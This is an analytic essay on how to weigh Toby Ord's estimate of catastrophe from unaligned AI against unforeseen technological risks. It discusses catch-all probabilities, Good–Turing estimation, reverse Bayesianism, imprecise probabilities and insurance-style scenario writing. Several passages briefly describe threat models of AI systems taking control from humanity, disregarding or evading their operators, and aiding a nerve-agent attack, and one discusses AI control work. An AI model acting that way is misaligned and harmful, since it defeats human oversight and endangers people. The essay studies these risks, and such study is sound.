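# Weighing unforeseen technological dangers against anticipated AI risks

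## What is being weighed: known AI risks and dangers nobody has described

In 2020 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, a book about existential catastrophes, which he defines as human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Ord estimated the chance that each of eleven possible causes would bring about such a catastrophe within the next hundred years. He gave the highest estimate to "unaligned" artificial intelligence, by which he mainly means AI systems that take control of the future away from people. "Unforeseen anthropogenic risks", meaning human-made dangers that nobody has thought of yet, tied for second place.

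| Cause | Ord's estimate, next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | about 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | about 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | about 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | about 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | about 1 in 10,000 |
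| Supervolcanic eruption | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All causes together | about 1 in 6 |

The "other" entry covers dangers that people have described but that Ord did not rate individually, such as nanotechnology and lasting dystopias. The rows add up to about 19 per cent, slightly more than 1 in 6, because Ord rounded them and because adding them double-counts any future in which two of the causes would have struck.

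Ord takes the empty entry seriously because he thinks earlier experts would have missed most of the table. If the scientific establishment of 1930 had been asked to list the existential risks of the coming century, he argues, it would have left out most of these, since physicists discovered fission only in 1938 and nobody had yet built a computer. A reader may conclude that forecasters are probably wrong about AI too, or that something worse than AI is on its way.

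### One author's judgements

Ord broke the AI figure into two steps in an interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He saw about a 50 per cent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, a 20 per cent chance that humanity loses control of its future in the process, which multiply to 10 per cent. An unforeseen danger has no known steps to multiply, so the 1 in 30 estimate for unforeseen dangers has even less support.

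In the book, Ord asks readers not to treat his estimates as completely objective, and says each could easily be three times higher or lower. The risk from AI could then be anywhere from about 3 to 30 per cent, and the risk from unforeseen dangers from about 1 to 10 per cent. These ranges overlap, so the unforeseen dangers could be the larger risk. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird (2020) found a factor of three surprisingly precise for such a subject, and thought uncertainty of orders of magnitude might still be appropriate.

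Forecasters normally earn trust through calibration, the match between the probabilities they state and how often the events happen. If a weather service gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on certain days, it should rain on about 30 per cent of them. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls how Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, made vague expert predictions checkable by tying each one to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Waiting does not work for human extinction. One could test a forecaster on smaller events and hope that the skill carries over, and Harford describes a project that does something like this by forecasting lesser AI disasters, down to a thousand deaths. Ord's table has no such record behind it. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) argues that all estimates of this kind, unlike most forecasts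 that policymakers see, lack a validated model or method. This objection describes the table correctly, but it also applies to low estimates, including any that a sceptic might put in place of Ord's.

Ord has made few public revisions to his risk estimates. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he reviewed climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. He judged the climate risk lower, the nuclear risk higher, and the picture for pandemics and AI mixed. He gave no new figures and said that none of the old ones had "moved that far". He did not revisit his estimate for unforeseen risks. In July 2026 he told Wiblin (2026) that his median date for transformative AI, meaning systems capable of taking over the world if they wanted to, was 2038.

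That date affects the 2020 calculation. Anyone who gives such systems an even chance of existing by 2038 should give them a better than even chance by 2100, so if the 20 per cent in the second step were unchanged, the product would now be above 1 in 10. The second step may also have changed, but it is hard to tell in which direction. In the 2024 talk, Ord observed that language models absorb a vast amount of writing about human values, which the game-playing systems of a few years earlier did not, but also that the race between the largest technology companies had made matters worse.

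### The catch-all before Ord

A catch-all is the category "anything not listed" in a list of possible outcomes or causes. The philosopher John Leslie included two in *The End of the World* (1996), his book on human extinction. *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review by the engineer Ronald Bracewell in Times Higher Education, reproduces Leslie's list, in which "Something-we-know-not-what" is the last entry under both natural and man-made disasters. Leslie cited a precedent, writing that the unknown danger would "come as a nasty surprise like the Antarctic ozone hole" and, like it, would result from technological advance. By then the ozone hole was no longer a surprise, and Leslie listed destruction of the ozone layer fourth among the risks "already well recognised".

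The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more general reason in *Existential Risks* (2002). He wrote that it would be foolish to be confident that people have already imagined all the significant risks, since later science and technology may well reveal new ways of destroying the world. He sorted existential risks into four families, each with an entry called "Something unforeseen": sudden extinction, permanent stagnation, a future that realises only a narrow band of what is desirable, and a slow loss of everything people value. He offered no number, but he ranked the causes of sudden extinction roughly by probability, as a basis for discussion. The unforeseen came seventh of eleven, behind nuclear war, badly programmed superintelligence and an engineered disease, and ahead of natural disease and asteroids.

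The catch-all entry is also needed when estimating humanity's chances in what Bostrom calls the direct way, which is to give each possible disaster a probability and subtract the sum from one. Without the entry, the probability of any danger nobody has imagined counts as part of the chance of success.

Bostrom can assign a probability to a danger nobody can name because he takes such a probability to measure the state of people's knowledge. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That turned out to be physically impossible, but he counts it as a real risk at the time because the people who had to decide could not be sure. A catch-all reflects the same sort of ignorance about causes that do not yet have names.

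### Anticipated, underappreciated, unforeseen

An ordinary house has all three kinds of danger. A kitchen fire is an anticipated danger, since the owner knows about it and keeps an extinguisher by the door. Carbon monoxide from an old boiler is often an underappreciated danger. The boiler's manual describes it, but the people in the house underestimate it. An unforeseen danger is one that nobody has described at the time of the forecast. For example, two new cleaning products might each be harmless when tested alone but give off a poisonous gas when used in the same room. Nobody could warn of this until a chemist tried the two together or a cleaner fell ill.

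People easily confuse underappreciated dangers with unforeseen ones, because both are missing from earlier lists of risks. In 2002, Bostrom left supervolcanoes off his list because he thought them too unlikely to end the world, but he noted that such hazards did not belong in his catch-all category for unforeseen risks either, since they had been foreseen. Eighteen years later, Ord rated a supervolcano a hundred times more likely than an asteroid or comet to cause an existential catastrophe. If Ord is right, the danger was underappreciated in 2002. Global warming, which is part of Ord's 1930 example, was also underappreciated rather than unforeseen. The idea that humans could cause it dates back to 1896, so scientists who left it out in 1930 would have been ignoring a published hypothesis. The distinction matters because paying more attention to published warnings can help with underappreciated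 dangers, but dangers that nobody has described need some other remedy.

An anticipated AI risk, in the same vocabulary, is a harm from AI that people have already described, whether or not it has happened. But AI can also be the source of an unforeseen danger, and Ord's table has no clear place for that. Aird pointed out that the AI entry is vague even about the known routes. AI systems might:

- disregard their operators' instructions and values altogether;
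- try to follow them and make a catastrophic mistake;
- faithfully serve a malicious or power-hungry operator;
- pursue what humanity believes it values, where on reflection it would want something else;
- upset something like the nuclear balance as a by-product, without any aims of their own.

Ord wrote mostly about the first of these routes and mentioned some of the others, and Aird could not tell how many of them the 1 in 10 estimate covers. If there is a sixth route that nobody has described, a forecaster who counts it as an AI risk raises the estimate for AI, while one who counts it as "unforeseen" lowers AI's share of the total, even if both think it equally likely.

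Unforeseen dangers also differ in when they can strike. Some are already possible but unnoticed. Nuclear bombs existed from 1945, for example, but scientists described how smoke from burning cities could darken and cool the planet, causing a nuclear winter, only in 1982 and 1983. Such dangers add to the risk this year, and researchers may find them by studying the world as it is more closely. Other dangers need technology that nobody has built, and they add no risk until it exists. Researchers in 1930 could not have found a laboratory capable of engineering a pandemic, however hard they looked, because genetic engineering was still more than thirty years away. AI may bring such inventions sooner. Ord remarked in his 2024 talk that faster progress in biology, the science he thought had gained most from AI, could open up new risks more quickly and leave less time to respond.

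Humanity's record of survival can be used to estimate an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural dangers, including those nobody has discovered. The estimate uses a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. As Ord explained to Wiblin and colleagues, his reference class is the roughly 2,000 centuries that *Homo sapiens* has existed. If natural causes carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion. The natural risk must therefore be far smaller, and Ord puts it below about 1 in 2,000 per century. Bostrom had urged caution about this kind of inference because people can only find themselves on a planet where life survived, so a long record of survival may reflect luck.

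However that dispute is resolved, the ceiling does not apply to technological risks. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for about eighty years and with advanced AI for far less, so nearly all of Ord's 2,000 centuries passed without either. Ord therefore labels his catch-all category "anthropogenic". The short record also leaves open which reference class to use for AI. None of the past technologies that somebody feared would end the world has done so, which gives a base rate of zero. Ord instead reasons from the position of orangutans and blackbirds, whose future a more intelligent species controls.

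### Three claims behind one phrase

"History should make us less worried about AI" can mean that an AI catastrophe is less probable than forecasters think. It can also mean that AI makes up a smaller share of total risk than they think, because there are dangers they haven't listed. Or it can mean that AI deserves less of the available money, talent and political attention. People switch between these meanings, but none of them follows from the others.

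Suppose a river town plans to build a flood wall, and a geologist then discovers a fault under the high street. The river is as likely to flood as before, but flooding is now a smaller share of the danger to the town. That alone doesn't settle whether the council should spend less on the wall. If nobody can do anything about the fault and the wall is cheap, the council should build it. Now suppose instead that there is no fault, but the engineers find that their gauge has been reading high and floods are half as likely as they had believed. If the town faces no other serious danger, flooding is still all of the serious risk, and the wall may still be worth its price. The wall can also become a lower priority without any news about danger, for instance if the county offers to pay for it.

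The estimated risk from AI, its share of the total risk and its priority can also vary separately. If unknown technologies proved more dangerous than Ord supposed, AI's share would shrink but his 1 in 10 estimate for AI would not change. Evidence that forecasters exaggerate every man-made risk alike would lower that estimate and leave the share about the same. (The arithmetic is in the discussion of how to assign such probabilities.) Aird notes that Ord's estimates mainly measure the scale of each problem, not how much work on it would help, how neglected it is or how many useful jobs and projects are open. Ord concedes in the book that nobody can work directly on unforeseen risks, though broader efforts to make the world take its future seriously may reduce them. A large unknown risk may therefore reasonably attract less targeted spending than a smaller known one. Some measures address both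 kinds of risk. For example, better air filtration in shared buildings, which Ord recommends, also works against germs that biologists have not yet described.

Critics of the estimates also face separate questions about the size of AI risk and the priority it deserves. *Critical review of The Precipice* disputes Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics, but grants that one could accept much lower risks and still hold that both causes are neglected and need far more attention. It argues that the size of the risk still matters because Ord's main thesis is that humanity is passing through a short period of uniquely high danger. A low enough figure would refute that thesis without settling how much to spend on AI. Harford complains that talk of AI doom distracts people from nuclear war, pandemics and financial collapse. That is a claim about priority, and it could be right even if Ord's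 1 in 10 were exactly correct.

Each claim therefore needs its own historical evidence. The case for lowering the probability of an AI catastrophe depends on how often warnings as specific as those about AI proved false. AI's share depends on how much of the harm from earlier technologies came from causes that nobody had described. The case for moving money and attention depends on which preparations, targeted or general, helped when the harm arrived.

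## How to assign probability to dangers not yet imagined

### Raising the unforeseen entry

The probabilities in Ord's table add up to about 19 per cent, and AI accounts for 53 per cent of that total. If a reader of technological history decides that Ord underestimated unforeseen dangers and raises their probability from 1 in 30 to 1 in 10, the total rises to about 26 per cent and AI's share falls to 39 per cent. The probability of an AI catastrophe stays at 10 per cent because the reader has learned nothing new about AI.

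AI's share of Ord's total risk is hard to change much by adjusting his estimate for unforeseen dangers. If that estimate were only 1 per cent, AI would make up 60 per cent of the total. To bring AI's share below a quarter, the estimate would have to exceed 24 per cent, which is more than all of Ord's other estimates put together.

A larger unforeseen risk directly lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe, because an earlier catastrophe could prevent a later one. If an unknown technology wipes out humanity in 2050, no AI system can take control in 2080. Suppose that the unforeseen danger has a 1 in 10 chance of striking, that it would always strike before AI did, and that it would leave nobody to build AI. A 10 per cent risk of AI catastrophe then falls to 9 per cent, because AI can cause a catastrophe only in the 90 per cent of futures where the unforeseen danger does not strike. In practice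 the reduction would probably be smaller. If each danger is equally likely to come first, it is about half a percentage point, and some existential catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship, need not stop anyone from building AI.

The calculation treats the two dangers as independent, and they may not be. Fast technological progress could bring both dangerous AI and inventions that nobody has thought of, so the unforeseen danger might be more likely in the futures where AI would otherwise have caused a catastrophe. If its chance in those futures were 20 per cent instead of 10, pre-emption could lower the AI risk by two percentage points, to 8 per cent, but those two points would represent futures in which another catastrophe happened first.

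Lowering the AI estimate by more than this because of past surprises requires a different argument, usually that forecasters who missed so much cannot be trusted about AI either.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for that kind of distrust. They began with scientific reports that put the chance of some disaster at, say, one in a billion. Such a figure is the probability of the disaster *if the report's argument is sound*. To get the probability that a decision-maker needs, one also has to allow for the possibility that the argument is unsound:

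P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X means that the catastrophe occurs, A means that the argument is sound, and the upright bar means "given". The first term is the report's estimate multiplied by the chance that its argument is sound. The second term is the chance that the argument is unsound multiplied by a fallback figure, the probability one would give the catastrophe on learning that the argument was unsound.

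In one example, a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed, and if it is, the probability of disaster is taken to be one in a thousand. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

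The same formula works for estimates of AI risk. All the inputs below are invented.

| Estimate if the argument is sound | Trust in the argument | Fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 2% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% | about 0.6% |
| 10% | 50% | 2% | 6% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 15% |

In the first row, a worried forecaster puts the risk at 20 per cent. The reader gives the forecaster's argument a weight of 50 per cent and the 2 per cent fallback the other 50, which yields 10 + 1 = 11 per cent. In the second row, a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1 per cent. The reader trusts this argument more, giving it a weight of 90 per cent and the 5 per cent fallback the other 10, which yields 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.59 per cent. The weighting reduces the ratio between the two estimates from 200 to about 19.

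The revised figure is a weighted average of the original estimate and the fallback, so doubt lowers estimates above the fallback and raises those below it. The unreliability of AI forecasts is therefore a reason for the worried forecaster to lower their estimate and for the sceptic to raise theirs, rather than a general reason to worry less. About 85 per cent of the sceptic's revised figure comes from the one-in-ten chance that the sceptical argument is wrong.

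Ord's own figure of 10 per cent, in the last two rows, could rise or fall, depending on the fallback. Ord and colleagues point out that practically any fallback is higher than an estimate close to zero and lower than one close to certainty. They expected estimates in between to change only trivially, perhaps from 10 to 10.001 per cent, but they had in mind scientific arguments with a small chance of error. A reader who gives an argument about AI only a 50 per cent chance of being sound can end up several percentage points from the argument's estimate.

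Ord and colleagues used the rate at which journals retract papers as a rough guide to how often arguments fail. The raw rate in a large medical database was about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower bound on the share of papers that are flawed, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also divide an argument into three parts that can each fail: the background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations.

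They applied this to the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. One fear was that the machine would create "strange matter", which might convert the planet into more of itself. An influential analysis put the danger below about two in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3 per cent, over a million times the analysis's upper limit on the danger.

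The safety argument did contain a mistake. It relied on the survival of the Moon and the stars, which have undergone natural collisions of the same kind. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that this evidence had the same weakness as humanity's long record of survival, since a destroyed planet has no observers. When they corrected for this, they got a risk below one in a trillion per year. The flaw had therefore raised the probability that the collider was dangerous only until the argument was corrected.

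Very small risk estimates are the most vulnerable to errors in the arguments behind them. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The physics may well yield such a number, but no human argument is reliable enough to support it as an estimate of the actual risk, because the chance that someone has misunderstood the physics is far larger.

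One remedy is to use several independent arguments. The analysis that Mangano co-wrote first showed that, on several theories, any black holes the collider made would evaporate at once. It then showed that if they did not evaporate and could consume the Earth quickly, cosmic rays would already have made black holes that destroyed certain dense stars, yet astronomers can see that those stars are old. The collider is dangerous only if both arguments fail. If each independently had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be 1 in 10,000. Likewise, two or three unrelated reasons support a sceptic's low estimate of AI risk, or a worried forecaster's high one, much better than a single reason does.

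### Where the fallback figure comes from

The formula is uncontroversial, since it follows from the axioms of probability, but it requires an estimate of the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues consider this the hardest number to estimate. They calculated how low it would have to be for the Large Hadron Collider experiment to be acceptable. If society would tolerate an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of destroying the Earth given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15 per cent. They thought it overly bold to assume so low a figure without a substantial argument for it, though a physicist could object that Ord and colleagues had no substantial argument for a higher one.

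The Castle Bravo nuclear test shows how little a failed model helps in estimating the probability of unimagined dangers. On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. The designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers understood the relevant theory, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

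Suppose someone had asked, the day before the Castle Bravo nuclear test, how likely the yield was to exceed 8 megatons. According to the model, this was unlikely. A cautious outsider would have allowed for the model being wrong, and would then have needed the probability of a very large explosion in that case, which the model could not provide. The outsider could have estimated a base rate by counting how often the yields of earlier tests exceeded their predicted ranges. Or the outsider could have asked the designers what they had left out and why, which might have led someone to reconsider the lithium-7 in the bomb's fuel.

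That second method does not always work. Ord and colleagues also describe Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, based on how fast it loses heat. He left out the heat from radioactive decay because nobody had discovered radioactivity. No review of his assumptions could have revealed the omission, although a reviewer could still have said that physics was young and the estimate might be far off. Only a general allowance for error covers both underappreciated factors, such as the lithium, and unforeseen ones, such as radioactivity.

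The Castle Bravo nuclear test also shows that a flawed model can underestimate danger, since the bomb's yield was nearly twice the top of the predicted range. But a single dramatic case cannot show that errors usually go in that direction, and people remember bombs that exceeded predictions better than those that fizzled.

With AI, the fallback is easy to set too low, because even if Ord's argument about losing control failed, AI could still contribute to a catastrophe by another of the routes that Aird listed, or by one that nobody has described. A fallback near zero assumes that every such route is closed. But people have feared many technologies because of arguments that later failed, and a reader who puts AI in the same class has grounds for a low figure, while one who thinks that past inventions tell us little about machines cleverer than their makers will want a higher one. Choosing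 a fallback therefore still requires settling the old dispute over which reference class AI belongs to, which the formula had seemed to avoid.

Some people objected that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. The fallback matters when there is some reason to expect more trouble from one choice than the other. A powerful new technology plausibly provides such a reason, but the unknown effects of doing without it also need some weight.

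### Counting the kinds seen once

If the fallback is so hard to judge, a method that needs no judgement would help. Statisticians can estimate, from data alone, the probability that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before, which they call the missing mass. Alan Turing devised the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations.

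Suppose a naturalist traps 20 moths: eight of one species, five of a second, four of a third, and one each of three more. Three species appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next moth belongs to a new species is 3 in 20, or 15 per cent.

We can use the 20 moths in the trap to estimate the chance that the next one caught will belong to a new species. Suppose we pick one of the 20 at random and set it aside. The chance that its species does not appear among the other 19 is exactly 3 in 20, because that happens only if it is one of the three singletons. The twenty-first moth, not yet caught, stands in nearly the same relation to the 20 in the trap as the one set aside does to the other 19, so the chance that it belongs to a new species is about 3 in 20.

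The same method is unreliable for technological disasters because it depends on features of the wood that technology lacks. Applying it would mean listing the harms of the past century, counting the kinds that happened only once, and using that count to estimate the probability that the next harm will be of a new kind.

Estimating the chance of unseen dangers from past accidents requires a stable population, just as a naturalist assumes that tonight's moths come from the same population as last night's. But inventors keep creating new kinds of danger. No sample of accidents from 1930, however large, could include one involving a nuclear reactor. The observations also have to be independent, but one accident or discovery changes the odds of the next. An oil spill leads to new rules for tankers, and a scientist who discovers one persistent pollutant looks for others.

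The analyst also has to decide what counts as a kind, because accidents have no equivalent of the species used to classify moths. Two analysts could apply the formula correctly to the same 20 cases of industrial poisoning and get very different results. An analyst who files all of them under "pollution" has no kinds seen once, so the estimated probability of a new kind is zero. An analyst who gives each chemical its own heading may have 20 kinds seen once, which makes the estimate 100 per cent.

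The larger difficulty is that the formula does not measure severity, just as a 15 per cent chance that the next moth will be a new species does not indicate the moth's size. It treats a new kind of rash and a new kind of plague alike, so a history of new allergies and collapsing bridges could produce the same estimate as one that included a surprise that nearly killed everyone. The formula also gives the chance that the *next harm* will be new, whereas Ord's 1 in 30 is the chance that an unforeseen danger will cause an existential catastrophe within a century. To get from one to the other, an analyst would need to know how many harms occur in a century and what fraction of the new ones are existential. No human-made existential catastrophe has yet occurred, so the record contains no cases from which to estimate that fraction.

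Good–Turing still gives a reason to expect new kinds of harm if an honest, sensibly sorted list of past harms consists largely of kinds that have occurred only once. In that case, leaving unforeseen dangers out of the table would be a mistake, but the method doesn't show whether their probability should be 1 in 30 or 1 in 3,000.

### Making room for a new danger

When someone describes a danger that was on nobody's list, forecasters have to decide how to adjust the probabilities they already held. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating beliefs, starts from a complete set of possibilities and shifts probability among them as evidence comes in. It provides no way to add a possibility that was missing from the set.

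In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, which they called reverse Bayesianism, for revising probabilities when a new possibility appears. The forecaster reduces the probabilities of all the old possibilities by the same proportion, so the ratios between them stay fixed. Suppose she gives AI catastrophe 10 per cent, an engineered pandemic 3.3 per cent, and everything else, including survival, 86.7 per cent. She then learns of a new danger and gives it 5 per cent, so she multiplies each of the old figures by 0.95. AI catastrophe falls to 9.5 per cent and the pandemic to about 3.1 per cent, and AI catastrophe is still about three times as likely as the pandemic.

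A forecaster who had already assigned a probability to unforeseen dangers can instead subtract the new danger's probability from that figure and leave AI at 10 per cent. If she had assigned 3.3 per cent to unforeseen dangers and thinks the new one deserves 1 per cent, 2.3 per cent remains for those still unforeseen.

But perhaps she should then top up the catch-all again. A discovery such as mirror life, the possibility of dangerous bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, uses up part of it and also shows that her list had a gap nobody had noticed. Someone who receives unexpected bills every month should conclude that her savings target was too low. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a theoretical study of agents who learn how causes and effects are connected, the basic agent never draws this lesson. She may have discarded her picture of the world several times after surprising observations,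 yet she always treats the current one as complete. The study then adds an agent who gives some probability to discovering an outcome outside her picture, though she cannot say what it will be. This agent has an extra reason to explore, since exploring may reveal something new as well as settle questions she already has. The addition follows a 2017 model by Karni and Vierø, in which people are aware that there are things they are unaware of.

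The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, in their book *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), reject reverse Bayesianism as a general rule because a newly imagined possibility can affect the old ones unequally. Imagine a detective who suspects the gardener three times as strongly as the cook because of muddy footprints under the window. A colleague then mentions something the detective had not considered, that a constable may have walked through the flower bed before the detective arrived. This possibility adds no new suspect, but it makes the footprints much weaker evidence against the gardener, so the detective should no longer suspect him three times as strongly as the cook.

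A defender of the rule could divide the change into two steps. The detective first adds the constable to the possibilities she considers, keeping the old ratios, and then reassesses the footprints in the ordinary Bayesian way. But she has received no new evidence for the second step; thinking of the constable was enough to change how strongly the footprints counted as evidence.

The objection matters for AI because the ratio between risks is often what is in question. Suppose a forecaster rated AI above engineered pandemics partly because she believed that only a few known families of germs could threaten everyone. Learning about mirror bacteria should raise her estimate of biological risk in general, so the old ratio of three to one should shrink. Discovering a new way for AI systems to evade their operators should increase it. A new danger from a battery material would probably have no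 bearing on either risk, and Karni and Vierø's rule would work well enough. The rule works when a surprise is irrelevant to the arguments for the existing estimates, but it can't be used to determine whether the surprise is irrelevant. People who cite past surprises as a reason to doubt AI forecasts are claiming that such surprises are relevant to those arguments.

### Whether there is a number to find

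All of these methods require a forecaster to give the catch-all at least a rough probability. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that forecasters can do this in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. He writes for people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time. He uses "unawareness" to mean both that many possible futures have not occurred to anyone and that the ones people have thought of are described too vaguely to evaluate.

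DiGiovanni's alternative uses imprecise probabilities, which represent a belief by a set of probability distributions instead of one. An evaluator first lists the outcomes that people have thought of, such as "a misaligned superintelligence takes over", and adds a catch-all for every other future. Each outcome is then split into more specific versions. In one version of the takeover, the AI system turns everything within reach into paperclips, and in another it leaves humans 1 per cent of the territory. Since nobody knows how to weigh these versions, the evaluator keeps several weightings, such as 80 to 20 and 20 to 80, and calculates an action's expected value under each. One action is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under *every* weighting. If its expected value is higher under some and lower under others, and the evidence gives no reason to prefer one weighting,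 the two actions are incomparable.

He applies this to work on AI control, meaning methods for keeping AI systems in check even when their aims conflict with those of their operators. He estimates that this work could do anything from lowering the probability that rogue AI systems determine the future by 2 percentage points to raising it by 1 point. It could raise the probability if, for instance, control measures made AI companies complacent. He admits that he made these numbers up and says this is the point, because any narrower range would also be made up. With such ranges, the work looks good on some assumptions and bad on others, so he concludes that concern for the overall good provides no reason for or against it.

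The catch-all makes this worse, because people don't discover possibilities at random. They tend to think of what interests them or what their friends discuss, and someone who wants to act may more easily think of reasons why acting will help. To draw the right conclusion from discovering a new danger, a forecaster would need to know how likely she was to discover it, given each possible content of the catch-all. DiGiovanni sees no way to estimate that precisely enough. The moth example is a less general form of this problem, and there the naturalist at least knew that the trap wasn't biased toward the species he hoped to find.

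Some philosophers accept imprecise probabilities and still reject the conclusion. DiGiovanni quotes Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities is wide enough to undermine the case for work on the long-term future. They don't think a reasonable set could include a probability which implies that efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni answers that they understate how easily such efforts could backfire. They disagree about how wide the range should be. Because DiGiovanni's own ranges are invented, he makes a stronger case for what would follow from wide ranges than for the claim that reasonable people must have them.

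Others say that unknown effects cancel out, much as Ord and colleagues said of the pencil. On this view, if nobody can tell whether overlooked consequences are good or bad, they should count for nothing on either side. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing the direction of the effects is no evidence that they balance exactly. Discovering one bad side effect, for example, should change what people expect of those still undiscovered, though it is unclear by how much. Critics respond that if the discovery provides information about the direction, people should adjust their estimates and use the new ones, and if it doesn't, they have no reason to move away from zero. He thinks there is a third case, in which several pieces of information point in different directions and nothing fixes their relative weight. The dispute depends on whether a rational person must always have a single betting price,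 because readers who believe this will not accept that there is a third case.

Another objection is that people cope with unawareness every day. A patient is right to take an antibiotic even though she cannot list everything it might do. DiGiovanni agrees about the antibiotic, but the patient cares about one infection, and doctors have seen the drug work many times. No one has yet seen AI policy work, and the total value of the future depends on far more than the outcome of one infection does.

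DiGiovanni's argument bears much more on priorities than on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Whether AI systems disempower humanity by 2100 is a narrower question than whether some programme makes all of history better on balance, and a range can be a useful answer to it. A forecaster who refuses to choose any point within Ord's overlapping ranges for AI and unforeseen dangers can still say that AI is far more dangerous than an asteroid, and that even a 3 per cent risk, the bottom of the range for AI, would justify a cheap measure that reliably reduced it. DiGiovanni's doubts are about whether a measure would be reliable, and they apply just as much to general preparations for the unknown, since stockpiles and stronger institutions can have unforeseen effects too.

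### Making the unknown part smaller

Even someone who cannot assign a probability to the catch-all can identify specific dangers within it. *Mining for Unknown Unknowns* (Sinclair-Desgagné, 2023) describes a search method that needs only a spreadsheet and no probabilities. The rows are known objects, the columns are known properties, and a cross marks each object that has a given property. For example, the rows could be industrial chemicals and the columns types of harm. The empty cells are combinations that nobody has observed, and the searcher examines them, especially in groups of objects that lack the same properties.

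Sinclair-Desgagné illustrates the method with a grid of three objects and three properties, in which five of the nine cells have crosses and four are empty. He then imagines a discovery that adds two objects, a property and six crosses. Only one of the new crosses falls within the original grid, so a searcher who had checked all four empty cells would have found that one and missed the other five. He regards such a find as a "seed" that may lead to the rest. His proof that a seed exists holds only if the discovery links at least one old object to an old property. The method could therefore reveal an unsuspected effect of a familiar chemical, but might find no trace of a danger from an entirely new kind of object. He leaves open whether it will work in practice, and with thousands of rows, most of them nearly empty, a searcher would badly need the probabilities that the method leaves out.

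In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) address the same problem for AI. They divide possible catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. They worry that analysts who rely on the historical record will treat the worst event so far as the worst possible. They propose imagining more catastrophes in detail, then having insurers price them.

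Carpenter and colleagues model their proposal on the American programme for terrorism insurance, which regularly sends insurers an invented attack. In one scenario, a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta scattered radioactive caesium over a specified part of the city in a specified wind. No such attack has happened, but the insurers had to estimate what it would cost them. For AI, one group would write similar scenarios, such as a terrorist using an AI system to design a nerve agent and releasing it on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters would estimate how often such an event might occur and how much damage it would do. The organisers would add the results to the estimate of total risk, publish the new total and commission the next scenario.

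The expected annual loss from a danger is its frequency multiplied by its average cost. To use invented figures, a disaster that happens once a century and costs $200 billion has an expected loss of $2 billion a year. An analyst who does no organised speculation might have a 25 per cent chance of thinking of it, so their estimate would be too low by an average of 75 per cent, or $1.5 billion a year. The shortfall is largest for dangers that are costly, frequent and hard to think of.

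Separating the writers from the underwriters also helps keep vivid stories from inflating the estimates. A vivid story makes a disaster feel likely, and someone who has spent a month writing one may believe it. Underwriters who had no part in the writing can assign a frequency close to zero to a story about the end of the world. Speculation could then reduce exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers, if the underwriters are good at estimating frequencies. The paper concedes that they might not be, because without an actual catastrophe there is nothing to check their figures against.

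Even when nobody can list all the possible outcomes, "something that is not on the list" is a clear event. It either happens or doesn't, and together with the listed events it covers every possibility. Carpenter and colleagues therefore go too far in one respect when they argue that reasoning with probabilities loses much of its meaning in this situation. Forecasters do lack evidence of how likely the event is. Ord estimates that probability by judgement, but *Dark Speculation* does not estimate it. The paper's model defines total risk as the sum of the observed, imagined and unimagined parts, but the published estimate would include only the first two.

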